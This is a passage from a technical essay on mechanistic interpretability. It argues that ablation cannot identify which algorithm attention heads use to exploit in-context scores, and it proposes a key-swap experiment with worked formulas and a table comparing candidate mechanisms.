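Removing a component can appear to improve an ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. The paper measures in-context learning by comparing predictions early and late in a text, and some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge, the context helps with more tokens, so the measured benefit rises even though the model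 has become worse. Similarly, damaging a model's prior preferences among outputs could raise the correlation between scores and probability changes without making the model better at using scores.

### Why a necessary component does not identify the algorithm

If future experiments removed the score-tracking heads completely, controlled for position and compensation, and found that the response to scores vanished, this would show that the heads are necessary for that response. It wouldn't establish that they run a policy-gradient step, because any mechanism that uses scores would fail without access to them.

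Knowing exactly which circuit a model uses may not tell us which algorithm it implements. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that one induction circuit can implement different statistical methods depending on the scale of its attention weights. The circuit compares the last few tokens with earlier parts of the sequence and gives each match a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching positions.

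Suppose it compares two tokens, and each matching position multiplies the weight by $e^\beta$. The full two-token context has appeared once before, followed by X. Three other places match in only one position, and Y followed each time. If we ignore places with no match, the probability of X is

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + 3e^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 5$, the exact match receives 98% of the weight, so the circuit relies on it almost entirely. With $\beta = 0.5$, it receives 35%, and the circuit predicts Y by combining weaker evidence. Removing the circuit would prevent both methods, so it can't show which one the circuit used. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their transformers on artificial sequences instead of text, but the same problem arises when a softmax head weights examples by score. The head copies the best example at a low temperature and nearly averages the examples at a high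 one, and removing it can't distinguish these cases.

### Swapping scores only in the keys

A better experiment would change the score information the heads receive without removing anything. It would use a prompt with its examples in random order, and a second version in which two examples, $i$ and $j$, have exchanged scores. After running both prompts, the experimenter would rerun the first, replacing the selected heads' keys at the two score tokens with those from the second run. The values, the order of the texts and every other head's keys would stay the same.

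Several details matter in practice:

- The two scores must have the same number of tokens, so that nothing else in the prompt moves.
- In models such as Llama 3, attention also encodes positions by rotating the keys. Simply exchanging the two keys after this step would exchange their positions too, whereas keys from the second run keep their original places.
- Several query heads share each key in these models, so the change should apply only to the selected query heads.
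- It should also apply only from the position where the new output starts, to avoid changing how the model reads the examples.

Let $u_i = W_O v_i$ be the vector that a head writes for each unit of attention to example $i$'s score token. If the keys determine attention through the scores alone, the two examples exchange their attention weights $a_i$ and $a_j$, and the head's output changes by

$$(a_j - a_i)(u_i - u_j)$$

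To test the construction, the experimenter should calculate these weights from the scores instead of measuring them. With linear weights, $a_j - a_i$ is proportional to $r_j - r_i$. With softmax weights, it is proportional to $\exp(r_j/\tau) - \exp(r_i/\tau)$. If the scores are evenly spaced, comparing a swap of the two lowest with a swap of the two highest would distinguish these rules, because the difference in weight is the same for both pairs under the linear rule but larger for the highest pair under softmax. The constant of proportionality or the temperature should be estimated from separate prompts, so that the test has no free parameters.

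The effect on the final output is harder to calculate because later layers transform what the heads write. The formula can be tested without that calculation by running the original prompt again and adding the calculated change to the hidden state in place of the key swap. If the formula describes the heads correctly, this run should give nearly the same output probabilities as the run with the key swap.

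In the three-output example, the raw linear layer gives the best output a probability of 40.1%. Swapping the keys of the best and worst examples should reduce this to 23.5% and leave the middle output at 36.3%. The swap should produce different results under other mechanisms, even though the earlier interventions would affect them similarly.

| Mechanism in the selected heads | Halving the heads in an ascending list | Swapping two scores in the keys |
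|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted aggregation | Weaker score correlation | Shift towards one text and away from the other, by the calculated amount |
| Copying the best example | Weaker score correlation | Large shift if the swap changes which example is best, otherwise almost none |
| Finding the highest score and aiming above it | Weaker score correlation | Wrong target score, but no direct shift towards either text |
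| Favouring recent examples | Weaker score correlation | No change |

The third mechanism could belong to a return-conditioned model, which mainly needs a target score. Its heads would write a number rather than the content of a text, and the direction of the change would show this.

The key swap can be compared with swapping the displayed scores in the whole prompt. If the prompt swap reduces the log-probability of a text by 1 and the key swap reduces it by 0.8, the selected heads account for most of the effect. A small effect from the key swap would be harder to interpret, because other heads would still read the original scores and might compensate. The experimenter could then extend the swap to more heads and see whether the effect grows.

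Like the score swap, the key swap cannot distinguish raw scores from centred ones. A test for centring would have to add up what all the selected heads write for each example, including heads that favour low scores.
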